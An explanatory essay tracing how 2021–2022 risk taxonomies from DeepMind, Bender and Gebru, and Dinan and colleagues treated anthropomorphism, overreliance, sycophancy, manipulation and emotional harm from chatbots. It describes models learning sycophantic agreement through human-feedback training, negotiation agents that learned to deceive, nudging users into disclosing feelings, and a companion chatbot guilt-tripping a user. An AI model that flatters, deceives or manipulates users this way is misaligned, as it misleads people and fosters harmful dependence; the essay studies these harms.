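# How early language-model risk taxonomies named anthropomorphism and overreliance, and why alignment research took them up later

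## What are these harms, and who was studying language-model risk in 2021?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. In 2021 and 2022, before most people had used one, researchers at universities and technology companies published structured lists of the harms these programs might cause. Many entries concerned the text itself or its misuse, such as slurs, leaked personal data, false medical advice and cheap propaganda. A smaller group concerned effects on users, who might treat a chatbot as human, trust it too much, give in to its influence or suffer emotionally from dealing with it. In the same years, other researchers worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system do, or try to do, what people want. Flattery by chatbots and emotional dependence on them became prominent subjects in alignment only later, although the two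 groups of researchers were never fully separate.

### Chatbots before ChatGPT

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, traces language models to speech-recognition work of the 1970s. To turn a recording into text, a program can score each candidate sentence by multiplying how likely the recording is if someone spoke that sentence by how likely the sentence is in the language. The language model supplies the second probability. By 2021 the models were neural networks of a design called the transformer, which takes neighbouring words into account as it processes each word, and developers trained them on enormous quantities of web text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could attempt a new task after a few examples in its prompt. Its training objective was still only to predict text, and did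 not include truth or the reader's welfare.

A conversational agent, also called a chatbot or dialogue system, interacts with its user through dialogue. Weidinger and colleagues noted that most customer-service bots, health chatbots and voice assistants in 2021 did not rely on a language model. Research prototypes came closer to what people now use. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes systems such as Meena, BlenderBot and DialoGPT, whose developers trained them on conversations from sources like Reddit, Twitter and film subtitles, sometimes adding a smaller curated set to teach particular conversational skills. Developers often judged these systems by how human-like or engaging people found them. Dinan and colleagues objected that none of the usual measures took real-world effects such as safety into account. Companion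 chatbots, which companies offer or people use as a friend, partner or confidant, already existed, and Replika was the best known. But ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so anyone writing about harm to users in 2021 had rather little to observe.

Next-word predictors became agreeable assistants largely through a three-step method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI researchers had applied it to text summaries by 2020.

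Raters come first. The language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and people mark the answer they prefer. Developers then fit a preference model, a second network that gives any answer *A* a single score, *r(A)*. They adjust it until its scores predict the raters' choices, typically with the formula

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two answers have equal scores, the rater should be equally likely to pick either one, and when the scores differ by two points, the rater should pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Finally, developers train the language model against the preference model. The language model answers new prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model drifts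 too far from the original, because hard optimisation can produce odd text that scores well but that no person would like.

The score estimates a rater's approval, not an answer's accuracy. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the preference model will score agreement highly and the language model will produce more of it. Alignment researchers call this kind of problem misspecification, meaning a gap between what a designer intended and the data, reward or training process they actually used.

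### Five harms in one conversation

Suppose a woman tells a companion chatbot that her sister has ignored her messages for a week out of jealousy, and that she plans to skip the family dinner. The chatbot answers that it knows exactly how much this hurts, that she is right about her sister, and that staying away is the healthy choice. She skips the dinner, and when she signs off that night, the chatbot says it will be lonely until she comes back. Some months later, she talks to the chatbot every evening and no longer speaks to her sister.

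Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits such as feelings, understanding or identity to a machine. The woman does this if she takes the remark about hurt to mean that the machine sympathizes with her. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish the user's attribution from anthropomorphic design, which is the names, voices, first-person phrasing and emotional language that developers put into a product. People may respond to a machine as though it had a mind even when they know it is a computer, since fluent language ordinarily comes from people who mean something by it. Freire and colleagues claim that fluent text is weak evidence for such attributions, but not that every one is wrong.

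Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. The chatbot's verdict on the sister is an example. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a popular definition in the literature is the tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. That definition works for arithmetic but fits this case badly, because nobody in the conversation knows whether the sister is jealous. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) tests for three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief; the reply shifts towards it; and the shift compromises epistemic integrity (roughly, faithfulness to the evidence). The chatbot's verdict meets all three, since it rests on one side's account of a quarrel. If the chatbot had said only that a week of silence sounds painful, that warmth would not have counted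 as sycophancy.

The definition of sycophancy is not settled, so any claim about who spotted the problem first depends on which behaviour the early warning described. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes substantive sycophancy, where the model's judgement shifts toward the user's opinion, from social sycophancy, which covers praise, validation and going along with the user's framing. Researchers broadly agree that substantive sycophancy is bad, but whether social sycophancy is bad depends on context. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) adds that praise and agreement can occur separately.

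Overreliance means trusting or depending on a system more than its performance or nature warrants, as the woman does when she skips the dinner because of what the chatbot told her. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use the word more narrowly, for behaviour. Trust is a state of mind, and people can rely on a system they hardly trust because they are short of time. In their example, a programmer accepts suggested code with a security hole in it, which can happen without any anthropomorphism.

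Manipulation is influencing a person by bypassing deliberation, inducing a faulty mental state or applying pressure. The line about loneliness may qualify, depending on the definition, since it gives the woman no reason to return except guilt. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which appeals to evidence and leaves room for reflection, and requires that the influence deliberately circumvent or degrade the target's capacity to reason. Under that definition, someone has to show that the model or the company that trained it had such a purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a distinction based on awareness, in which manipulation works without the person's full awareness or understanding. An obvious guilt trip is harder to classify as manipulation on that basis.

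Emotional harm is distress, dependence or loss of well-being arising from interaction with a chatbot. One form is emotional reliance, which is dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company to the detriment of other relationships or of well-being. The months of evening conversations may be an example, but the story leaves out how lonely she was to begin with, and without a comparison nobody can tell whether the chatbot displaced her sister or provided company she already lacked.

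The five terms describe different kinds of things, which is why one can contribute to another. Anthropomorphism is a way users interpret a model, sycophancy is a feature of the model's output, and overreliance is something users do. Manipulation is a means of influence, and emotional harm is a result. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that human-like language makes users think a model is more competent and trustworthy, and that sycophancy discourages checking by confirming what users already believe. They also suggest that emotional attachment could increase reliance on a chatbot for practical tasks, but leave that link to future research. The chain in the example is therefore plausible but partly conjecture.

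### ELIZA and the voice assistants

Little of this was new in 2021. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that scanned a typed sentence for keywords and applied a matching rule to turn it into a reply. As *The Limits of Computation* recounts, its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a therapist who mostly repeats the patient's words as questions. Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, highlights a passage in the same paper where Weizenbaum observed that important decisions increasingly followed computer output and that ELIZA showed how easily a program creates an illusion of understanding, "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility". His warning that "a certain danger lurks there" describes anthropomorphism leading to overreliance. In a 1976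 book he recalled how deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR, and how his secretary, who knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

These reports are anecdotes. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) found several versions of the famous dialogue and signs that someone had tidied it before publication, but could not identify the woman in it. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a platform for experiments on how people interpret machines, but never pursued them. Controlled evidence came from other researchers. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley classed overreliance on automation as "misuse", the opposite of ignoring a machine that works. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Kim and Sundar in which people found information more credible when it came from more human-like chatbots. Voice assistants such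 as Apple's Siri then brought conversational agents into ordinary homes. Dinan and colleagues reproduce an exchange from a 2018 study in which a participant told Siri that he was taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks he could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the participant concluded that he could drink until then. The researchers rated the potential harm as death.

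### What a risk taxonomy is for

The 2021 lists gathered this scattered knowledge and applied it to language models. A risk taxonomy sorts a technology's possible harms into named categories, so people in different departments can use the same words and spot gaps more easily. Weidinger and colleagues also asked where each harm originates, because the answer can point towards a remedy. If a model leaks private data because the data was in its training set, for example, developers can start by cleaning the training set.

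A taxonomy can list a harm that affects one user in ten beside a harm that never happens. DeepMind acknowledged this in its report by separating "observed" harms from "anticipated" ones, which it thought possible but which nobody had yet shown to be a significant concern. To estimate how likely a harm is, researchers have to run experiments, follow users over time or count cases. Ibrahim and colleagues counted cases by searching 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for signs of overreliance. Even that measures what people report, which is not the same as how often overreliance happens. A harm's inclusion in a 2021 list is therefore good evidence that researchers had thought of it, but poor evidence that they expected it to be common or serious.

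### Two research communities

Most of the people who wrote these lists belonged to the AI ethics community, which studied the present social harms of AI, or drew on its work. Researchers in this community asked whom a system disadvantages, whose values it reflects and who is responsible for the harm it does. Many published at two conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). They worked in universities and in company research or "responsible AI" teams, and the two groups often wrote papers together. Dinan's co-authors came from Facebook, Heriot-Watt University, Bocconi University and the start-up Alana AI, and one was an independent ethics adviser.

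The alignment community studies how to control the goals and behaviour of increasingly capable AI, and many of its members are concerned with catastrophic risk. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its concerns to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more capable than people, and its technical agenda to the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The problems in that paper included reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing what the designer wanted, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising work too large or too hard for people to check. In 2021 alignment researchers worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and the newly founded Anthropic, at non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in a few university centres. They published at machine-learning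 conferences and, more than is usual in a technical field, on web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

Roytburg and Miller summarize the difference as control versus justice. Safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to institutions and data that perpetuate old inequities. In the case of the woman and her sister, an alignment researcher might ask what reward had made the agreeable answer likely, while an ethics researcher might ask which users such answers mislead and who profits from the nightly visits. The two questions are compatible, and some people were in a position to ask both. Zac Kenton, a co-author of DeepMind's list, was also the first author of a 2021 paper that the list cites as AI safety literature. Another co-author, Geoffrey Irving, had earlier proposed debate between AI systems as a way for people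 to supervise them. Roytburg and Miller also found many authors who had worked in both fields, although most collaborations stayed within one.

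## What did DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy say about people and chatbots?

Weidinger, Kenton, Irving and 20 colleagues wrote DeepMind's list. They started work in autumn 2020, finished in summer 2021 and published it that December. They gathered possible harms from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, race and gender, and from news stories and civil society groups, then added others from their own experience. They listed 21 risks in six areas and illustrated most of them with a short invented exchange between a user and a model.

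Five of the six areas cover discrimination and toxic language, leaked or inferred private information, false information, deliberate misuse, and wider effects on jobs, access and the environment. The other, area V, covers "human-computer interaction harms", which arise because a system talks with its user. Its three entries are on anthropomorphism and overreliance, exploiting users' trust, and assistants whose names or voices reinforce stereotypes about gender or ethnicity. The list has no entry on sycophancy.

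### From human-like language to unsafe use

To illustrate overreliance, the authors invented a user who feels anxious and sad and asks a chatbot for therapy, or for a friend. The chatbot replies that it is "a fully qualified CBT practitioner" and asks when the user feels anxious. (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment.)

The reasoning behind the example is roughly that people use natural language mainly with other people, so a machine that uses it fluently seems human-like. Users then infer other traits that normally come with fluent speech, such as a stable identity, empathy, the ability to see someone else's point of view, and rational reasoning. As a result, they overestimate what the system can do and trust it too much. They rely on it for something it cannot safely do, such as psychotherapy, or act on its answers without checking them. An ordinary factual error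 can then cause harm that proper oversight would have prevented.

The example doesn't illustrate this argument very cleanly, because a user who believes a chatbot's false claim to a professional qualification might come to harm without attributing any feelings to the machine. The argument doesn't depend on a false claim, since fluent language is supposed to be enough. An example in which the user confided in a chatbot that had said nothing about its credentials would have tested the idea better.

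Weidinger and colleagues doubt that users have to mistake a chatbot for a person before they respond to it socially, so reminding them that it is a machine may not prevent this. They cite a 2012 study by Kim and Sundar, who use the term "mindless" anthropomorphism for cases where people respond socially to a more human-like chatbot even though they know it is not human. "Mindless" here means that people respond without reflection, not that they are stupid or hold a false belief that someone could correct.

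*All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a later DeepMind paper, draws on psychology to explain why this happens. People know far more about people than about anything else, so when something unfamiliar behaves a little like a person, they fill the gaps with what they know about humans. They also want to make sense of the things around them and to have company. In one study the paper cites, participants saw a vaguely humanoid robot as markedly more human-like after researchers made them more aware of their own loneliness. In experiments from 1994, people applied norms of politeness and gender stereotypes to computers even though they knew they were dealing with machines.

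Users can therefore enter the same chain in two ways, which call for different remedies. Some mistake the machine for a person, while others react to it without making that mistake. Google's People and AI Research group had warned that users who make the mistake may disclose too much or rely on the system too heavily, and it advised designers to communicate clearly what the technology is and what it cannot do. That should help those users but do much less for the others. To help them, a designer would probably have to change how the chatbot talks.

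Weidinger and colleagues mention two further effects of anthropomorphism. Users may be disappointed when they try the system in a setting that doesn't suit it, which they count as a psychological harm. People who see the system as an agent with its own intentions and identity may also blame it when something goes wrong, which shifts responsibility away from its developers. This second effect harms accountability more than the individual user, and it is the part of the entry that most resembles the AI ethics community's usual concerns.

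### From trust to disclosure and nudging

According to the entry on exploiting trust, users may tell a chatbot thoughts, opinions and feelings that a company would otherwise struggle to collect. Some may do so because they see the chatbot as human-like and trust it as they would a person, others because it is *not* a person and so will not judge them. The report quotes the founder of Woebot, a mental health chatbot company, who said that stigma is often the main reason people don't talk to one another, and that it goes away when you remove the human.

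Both explanations can apply to the same user, which makes the problem more awkward than simple deception. A user might confide in a chatbot because it seems human, while still feeling safe because it also seems like a machine.

A chatbot could obtain more information by nudging users, which means changing their behaviour in a predictable way without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. In conversation, a speaker can do this by raising some themes before others or by framing a question in a certain way, and the listener may not notice. In the authors' example, a user asks what to cook for dinner, and the chatbot replies that it depends on their mood and asks how they are feeling. The user's answer gives away emotional information, which a company could use for surveillance or to build what the authors call "addictive applications". Most people wouldn't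 find the question manipulative, and it might even lead to a better recipe.

Weidinger and colleagues cite three studies. In the first, people who talked to a human-like chatbot disclosed more private information than people who talked to a machine-like one. In the second, customer-service users more often accepted intrusive behaviour from chatbots that they found helpful. In the third, researchers trained two programs to negotiate with each other in natural language and reported that the "agents have learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". Training produced this behaviour because deception helped the programs reach their goals. Weidinger and colleagues infer that a conversational agent with more targeted training could learn to nudge or deceive people.

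That inference is reasonable but is a fairly large step because, unlike a bargaining game, a conversation with a general-purpose chatbot has no clear winner. The negotiation study also matters because it concerns a system that acquires a bad behaviour through its objective. Alignment researchers study this kind of failure, and the taxonomy discusses the study in an entry about privacy and trust. The taxonomy also cites the 2021 alignment paper led by Kenton for the point that hidden or harmful nudging can be a safety hazard as well as an ethical one.

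The same entry compares chatbots with recommender systems, which choose the next video or game to offer someone. Earlier research had linked recommenders to polarised opinions and reduced well-being, and one study found that video recommenders "induce excessive use behaviour". The entry suggests that a chatbot might have similar effects if developers optimised it for similar measures. Users could then feel that their time had not been well spent, and their well-being might fall.

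This is probably the passage in the 2021 report that comes closest to later worries about companion chatbots. It identifies a commercial motive and a training target, and it predicts an effect on the user's life outside the conversation. It also argues by analogy, since the well-being research it cites is about digital media in general. That research reports associations, which cannot by themselves show that the media made anyone unhappy.

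### Harm to users outside area V

Some of the most serious potential harms to users appear elsewhere in the list. Under false information, the authors describe a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and the chatbot replied that it thought they should. Under private and sensitive information, they note that truthfully answering a question about suicide methods misses the chance to direct the person to a helpline. They also warn that learning of a grave diagnosis from a machine, with no professional there to help, could worsen the distress.

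Weidinger and colleagues sorted risks mostly by mechanism, so a harmful answer went under false information if the problem was that it was wrong or poor, regardless of its effect on the person who read it. As a result, anyone who wanted to know how a language model might emotionally harm a distressed person would have to put the answer together from at least three areas.

In the section on false information, they also argue that a model that gives correct answers 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people are more likely to depend on it. Suppose someone asks each model 1,000 questions and checks every answer from the worse model but none from the better one. They would act on all ten of the better model's errors and none of the worse model's 500. This result depends entirely on how people adjust their checking, and a user who kept checking would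 be better off with the more accurate model. Still, developers cannot expect overreliance to disappear as their models improve.

Two remarks come close to describing sycophancy. The authors say that a false answer can make someone more confident in an unfounded opinion they already held. They also borrow Dinan and colleagues' idea of a "yea-sayer" effect, in which a chatbot agrees with a user who has brought up a harmful stereotype. They are worried about polarisation in the first case and about the group the stereotype demeans in the second. They do not suggest that these models might generally tend to agree with users, or that training on raters' preferences might produce that tendency.

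The 2021 list covered the five harms unevenly. Anthropomorphism and overreliance shared a named entry. Manipulation had only part of an entry, and the authors were undecided about its place. The heading in the body of the report mentions nudging and manipulation, but the overview table describes the same risk as exploiting trust "to obtain private information". Emotional harm came up in passing in several places, and sycophancy hardly came up at all.

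### What the authors counted as observed

The authors label 11 of the 21 risks "observed", their term for well-documented problems that now need a mitigation strategy and ways to test models. The other ten are "anticipated". In area V, only the entry on stereotypes is "observed".

| Entry in area V (2021) | Label | Works in the report's evidence table | In the 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism leading to overreliance or unsafe use | Anticipated | 1 | Still one entry, anticipated |
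| Exploiting trust, nudging or manipulation | Anticipated | 3 | Two entries, both anticipated |
| Stereotypes through implied gender or ethnicity | Observed | 4 | Still one entry, observed |

The table lists one work for anthropomorphism, Kim and Sundar's study, and eleven for stereotypes and discrimination in a model's text, a risk in area I. The authors acknowledged that "research on human interaction with powerful language agents is sparse". They said this was partly because researchers who study how people use computers had little access to such agents.

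The entry also offers less evidence for each successive step from human-like language to unsafe use. Several studies, some about robots, support the claim that people attribute more human traits to more human-like systems. Kim and Sundar's finding about credibility supports the next step, from attributing human traits to trust. The entry cites no study for the last step, in which misplaced trust leads someone to use a chatbot unsafely.

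However, the two labels do not reflect a clear difference in the kind of evidence. The evidence that companies gave assistants female names and submissive manners came from voice assistants, including a study of five in South Korea, rather than from language models. The evidence on anthropomorphism also came from older technology. The labels probably differ because anyone can inspect a product's name and voice, but finding out whether people trust it too much takes an experiment.

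The report's discussion of remedies has a similar gap. The authors trace risks to points of origin such as the choice of training data, the way a model learns, its computing costs and the purposes people use it for. They connect five of the six areas to at least one of these points, but not area V. The abstract attributes area V's harms partly to training objectives and partly to product design. Either explanation could have become a research programme, but the report develops neither. On overreliance, it mostly asks for more research on how people interact with powerful chatbots.

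### What the authors left out

Weidinger and colleagues excluded from their taxonomy risks that they expected to depend on "capabilities that are several years in the future" and "risks that depend on superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. For some of these long-term risks, they referred readers to the literature on AI safety and existential risk, including the paper led by Kenton.

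This is good evidence that the authors drew a boundary, but they based it on date and capability. They did not say that only ethicists should deal with manipulation or misplaced trust. One of their stated aims was to broaden and structure discussion of "AI safety and ethics" together, and they wrote that false beliefs about a model could create safety risks later on. An alignment researcher reading the report in 2021 would have found several reasons to be interested in area V.

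The authors also excluded risks that depend on specific applications, and this exclusion may have mattered more for companion chatbots. Someone who depends emotionally on a chatbot usually depends on a particular product, with a persona, a memory of earlier conversations and perhaps a subscription. The authors covered general conversational agents and mentioned "companionship agents" as a possible future use, but they did not examine any companion product in detail.

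### The 2022 version

The same 23 people published a shorter version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues), at FAccT in June 2022. In it they describe their method more fully. They held workshops at DeepMind to imagine what might go wrong, then searched the literature for gaps. They kept the six areas. The abstract still refers to 21 risks, but the paper has only 20 under separate headings because they merged some entries and split another.

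They split the entry on exploiting trust in two. One half kept privacy, and the other covered nudging, deception and manipulation under a new heading. The new entry starts from familiar biases in human judgement and suggests that a conversational agent could learn to trigger them to achieve some objective. They moved the negotiation study here, along with Kim and Sundar's "mindless" effect, which had supported the entry on overreliance in 2021. They now used the effect to argue that a chatbot could manipulate even people who know it is a chatbot.

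Manipulation therefore became more prominent, but Area V no longer has the therapist example, the comparison with recommender systems, or the passage on lower well-being. The privacy entry still mentions "addictive applications". The limit on applications is also more explicit, with "chatbots for psychotherapy" given as an example of what the taxonomy would not cover.

The labels had more practical effect in the 2022 version. Weidinger and colleagues called a risk observed if there was already evidence of it from language models, and anticipated if it was likely enough to deserve attention. They gave each observed risk a paragraph on evidence and another on mitigation, but gave anticipated risks only a shorter description. For area V as a whole, they suggested careful product design and penalising or filtering certain outputs, such as a model's references to itself. But their summary table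 listed no remedy for overreliance, because its remedies for area V, more inclusive design and non-gendered or multiple voices, deal with stereotypes.

They did explain why progress might be slow. To study these harms, researchers have to analyse how a user and a model interact, but most tests of language models examined the model by itself. A benchmark that counts slurs in a thousand outputs involves no users, so it cannot show whether a person has begun to trust the model too much.

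### What later researchers did with it

Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, who co-wrote the taxonomy, returned to the subject in the 2024 paper on anthropomorphism. By then large numbers of people were using conversational AI, and Akbulut and colleagues could treat human-likeness as the source of a range of harms. They argue that it encourages trust and attachment, which may lead users to give up their privacy, become emotionally overreliant or grow vulnerable to manipulation and coercion. In 2021 the main danger was that users would overestimate what a chatbot could do. Attachment is the important addition, because a person can become attached to a chatbot while judging its abilities accurately.

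They also distinguish two sources of human-like behaviour. Developers choose some features deliberately, such as emojis or an icon that suggests someone is typing. Other features are by-products of training on human writing, which contains countless first-hand accounts of feelings and experiences. A company can quickly remove a typing icon, but removing every suggestion of an inner life from a model's prose would be much harder and might make the model less useful.

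Much of the supporting evidence still came from robots and voice assistants. Studies had found that realistic voices increased emotional trust, and that users who felt close to a voice assistant were reluctant to switch to an equally capable one. That reluctance is a better sign of attachment than anything in the 2021 report, because a user who cared only about performance would have no reason to object to switching.

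Human-likeness may not always lead people to disclose more. The 2021 report cited a study in which people gave more private information to a human-like chatbot, but human-like robots in healthcare may make patients feel ashamed and therefore less willing to share important information. Both results could be right, since a robot in the room may feel more like a witness than text on a screen does. Akbulut and colleagues accept that the effects of anthropomorphism are often benign, but they complained in 2024 that companies did not treat it as a primary consideration when releasing models and that few evaluations of it existed.

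In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe a database, run from MIT, of 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. To organise the database, they started with DeepMind's taxonomy and revised it as they tried to fit in risks from the other documents. The first six of their seven domains still correspond, in order, to DeepMind's six areas.

Their human-computer interaction domain has two parts. "Overreliance and unsafe use" keeps the 2021 wording, but its description now includes emotional dependence, inappropriate relationships with AI systems and weaker social ties. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who hand over important decisions to AI systems, or have less control because the systems decide for them, until they feel disempowered or lose mental abilities through disuse. In 2021 this was little more than a remark about users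 yielding control to a chatbot they trusted blindly. They moved stereotypes to the discrimination domain.

Manipulation fits less well. The description of overreliance refers to malicious actors who exploit a user's trust, and a separate entry on targeted manipulation covers people who use AI to gain an advantage over others. Both involve a person behind the manipulation, whereas the 2022 paper had also included the possibility that a chatbot learns to manipulate because doing so serves its objective, with no malicious person involved.

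Slattery and colleagues also looked for risks that the literature neglects. Their examples are the welfare of AI systems, which appears in 3% of the frameworks, and risks from several AI systems interacting, which appear in 7%. Overreliance and loss of autonomy are not among their examples, which fits the impression that these harms had become standard entries by 2026. But the database is not an independent test of DeepMind's categories. Area V was in the scheme from the start, so being able to sort later lists under it is only weak evidence that their authors would have chosen the same heading independently.

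## Which other ethics and industry teams listed the same harms in 2021 and 2022?

At least three other teams wrote about harm to users in 2021 before DeepMind published in December. The harms they listed are therefore better evidence of independent agreement than a later database that started from DeepMind's headings. But the teams did read one another's work. Both papers from July 2021 cite the one from March, and DeepMind borrowed an idea from one of the July papers.

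A small literature on chatbot ethics already existed. At AIES in 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues presented *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, which covered bias, adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a system fail), privacy, safety, reinforcement learning and reproducibility. They saw well before ChatGPT that chatbots trained by reward needed separate attention. But their main topics did not include users trusting a chatbot too much or becoming attached to one.

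### Readers who supply the meaning

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) explained why people might take a machine's text more seriously than it deserves. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru had co-led Google's AI ethics team. The paper was already well known when it appeared at the FAccT conference in March 2021, because Gebru had left Google three months earlier in a dispute over it. The University of Washington's page of press coverage on *Stochastic Parrots* includes a headline about the paper that "forced" her out, though Google described her departure as a resignation.

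Much of the paper concerns training data and the drawbacks of ever larger models, and the argument about readers takes up only a page or so. People who talk to each other share some background knowledge, and each keeps track of what the other believes and wants. When they read a stranger's writing, they similarly build a partial picture of who wrote it and why. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model's text has no intention behind it, but that readers apply the same skills and find one anyway. They write that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". Readers may then wrongly assume that a person or organisation is accountable for the truth of the text.

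The authors expected this to increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. In one of their examples, from 2017, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" in Arabic into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Someone who can't read the original wouldn't notice the error. But the case is weak evidence about fluency, because a two-word greeting is too short to seem fluent. The authors acknowledged that the phrase was short and suggested that longer passages would hide errors better.

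The argument about readers doesn't depend on the controversial claim that language models have no access to meaning. Even if a model represents a good deal about the world, readers could still attribute to it beliefs and responsibilities that it lacks. Unlike DeepMind's version, the argument also applies outside conversation, because readers can make the same mistake with a machine-written article.

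In their section on risks, Bender and colleagues treat manipulation as something people do with a model. For example, an extremist group could fill a message board with generated posts so that a potential recruit feels surrounded by people who share its views. The psychological harm they describe comes from reading stereotypes or abuse about one's own group and, like the manipulation, does not require a relationship with a chatbot.

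"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" mostly recommends steps to take before anyone trains a model. Developers should collect only as much data as they can document, find out what affected people value, and hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. The paper also raises the possibility of watermarking generated text so that it can be detected. A watermark might help readers who think a person wrote the text, but would do less for people who respond socially to a machine even though they know it is one. The conclusion calls work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development", where developers need to understand the effects in advance.

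### Three ways a reply can be unsafe

In July 2021 Dinan and colleagues sorted the dangers of open-ended chatbots into three "effects". They pointed out that an otherwise harmless reply such as "I agree with you!" becomes harmful after a hateful remark. A test that examines replies one at a time will miss this.

In the instigator effect, also called the Tay effect, the chatbot itself produces harmful content. Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft launched in March 2016 and shut down because it produced offensive language. In the yea-sayer or ELIZA effect, the user says something harmful and the chatbot agrees or otherwise responds badly. When researchers told Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it went along with the claim. In the impostor effect, the chatbot gives unsafe advice in situations where a mistake could be dangerous, such as a fire, a medical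 question, or a conversation about self-harm.

Their example of the impostor effect is the exchange in which a man asked Siri about drinking while on a painkiller. It doesn't quite fit their definition, because Siri gave no advice about drinking but set an alarm, which the man took as advice. That looks more like the mechanism in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, where the user supplies the meaning. A filter for bad medical advice would not have blocked Siri's response.

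The paper suggested that better data and modelling choices might reduce the instigator effect. To avoid the yea-sayer and impostor effects, a chatbot has to recognise what kind of situation it is in, and could then consult a human expert. Emily Dinan and Y-Lan Boureau, who co-wrote the paper, had already helped to build a cruder safeguard, a classifier that detected requests for medical advice and triggered a stock reply. Healthcare chatbots tended to avoid free generation altogether and take their answers from material written by experts.

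### How close the yea-sayer effect is to sycophancy

Dinan and colleagues quote a dictionary definition of a yea-sayer as someone "who habitually agrees uncritically", which would describe a sycophantic chatbot quite well. The effect they defined is narrower than sycophancy in one respect, because the user must first say something harmful. A chatbot that agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, or extravagantly praises a dull poem, is sycophantic but doesn't show the yea-sayer effect. The effect is broader in another respect, because it includes confused or evasive answers to a racist remark, which aren't flattery.

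The proposed cause is different too. The 2021 paper blamed a lack of contextual understanding. A chatbot might repeat an offensive claim without understanding what it was endorsing, much as ELIZA parroted its users' words. Later researchers looked more to training on human approval, which can reward agreement even when a model has represented the claim correctly. Better language understanding, the 2021 paper's remedy, should help a chatbot that doesn't understand what it endorses, but it could make an approval-trained chatbot worse by improving its predictions of what the user wants to hear.

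The paper also includes a test for the yea-sayer effect, which shows how hard agreement was to measure. The test paired names of social groups with insulting adjectives and put each pair into the forms "X are Y", "X are usually Y" and "I think X are Y", which produced 510 inputs. Three automatic methods were used to judge whether a reply endorsed the insult. One checked for positive sentiment, another checked for the absence of a negation such as "not", and the third was a classifier trained to recognise replies that are offensive in context.

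The methods often contradicted one another. For DialoGPT, one of the chatbots tested, 76% of replies had positive sentiment and the classifier marked 72% as offensive, which suggests widespread agreement. Yet 96% contained a negation, which suggests widespread disagreement. The transcripts showed that more than half of DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted", a phrase typical of Reddit, and went on to agree with the user. The negation check had wrongly counted the "don't" in these replies as a sign of disagreement.

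Small changes in wording also affected how the chatbots responded. The larger of two BlenderBot models could agree strongly with one version of an insult and mildly disagree with another. For the smaller model, the sentiment method gave the same result for all three versions only 29% of the time. Dinan and colleagues treated this as a lack of robustness. But adding "I think" to a claim also marks it as the user's opinion, and later sycophancy tests rely on changes of that kind. Comparing agreement with and without "I think" would have been a small sycophancy test. Dinan and colleagues reported only how often the results matched, which can't show whether the chatbots deferred to opinions or just reacted to wording.

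### A companion that tells people what they want to hear

The same paper comes closest to later concerns in a passage on conflicting values, which is not about any of the three effects. The authors imagine a chatbot that keeps lonely people company. They worry that it might displace human companionship, create "an unhealthy reliance on a bot" and leave people less motivated to deal with others. Users might also become less tolerant of human friends, who are not always patient or available.

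They then imagine a companion that always tells people what they most want to hear, even if this reinforces an addictive habit. They ask whether governments should regulate it like a drug or let people decide for themselves how to use it. As a possible compromise, they suggest defaults and nudges that make the better choice easier without removing the others. They do not assume that a companion would be bad on balance, and note that the verdict on one that comforted millions of people and harmed a handful would depend on the ethical theory applied.

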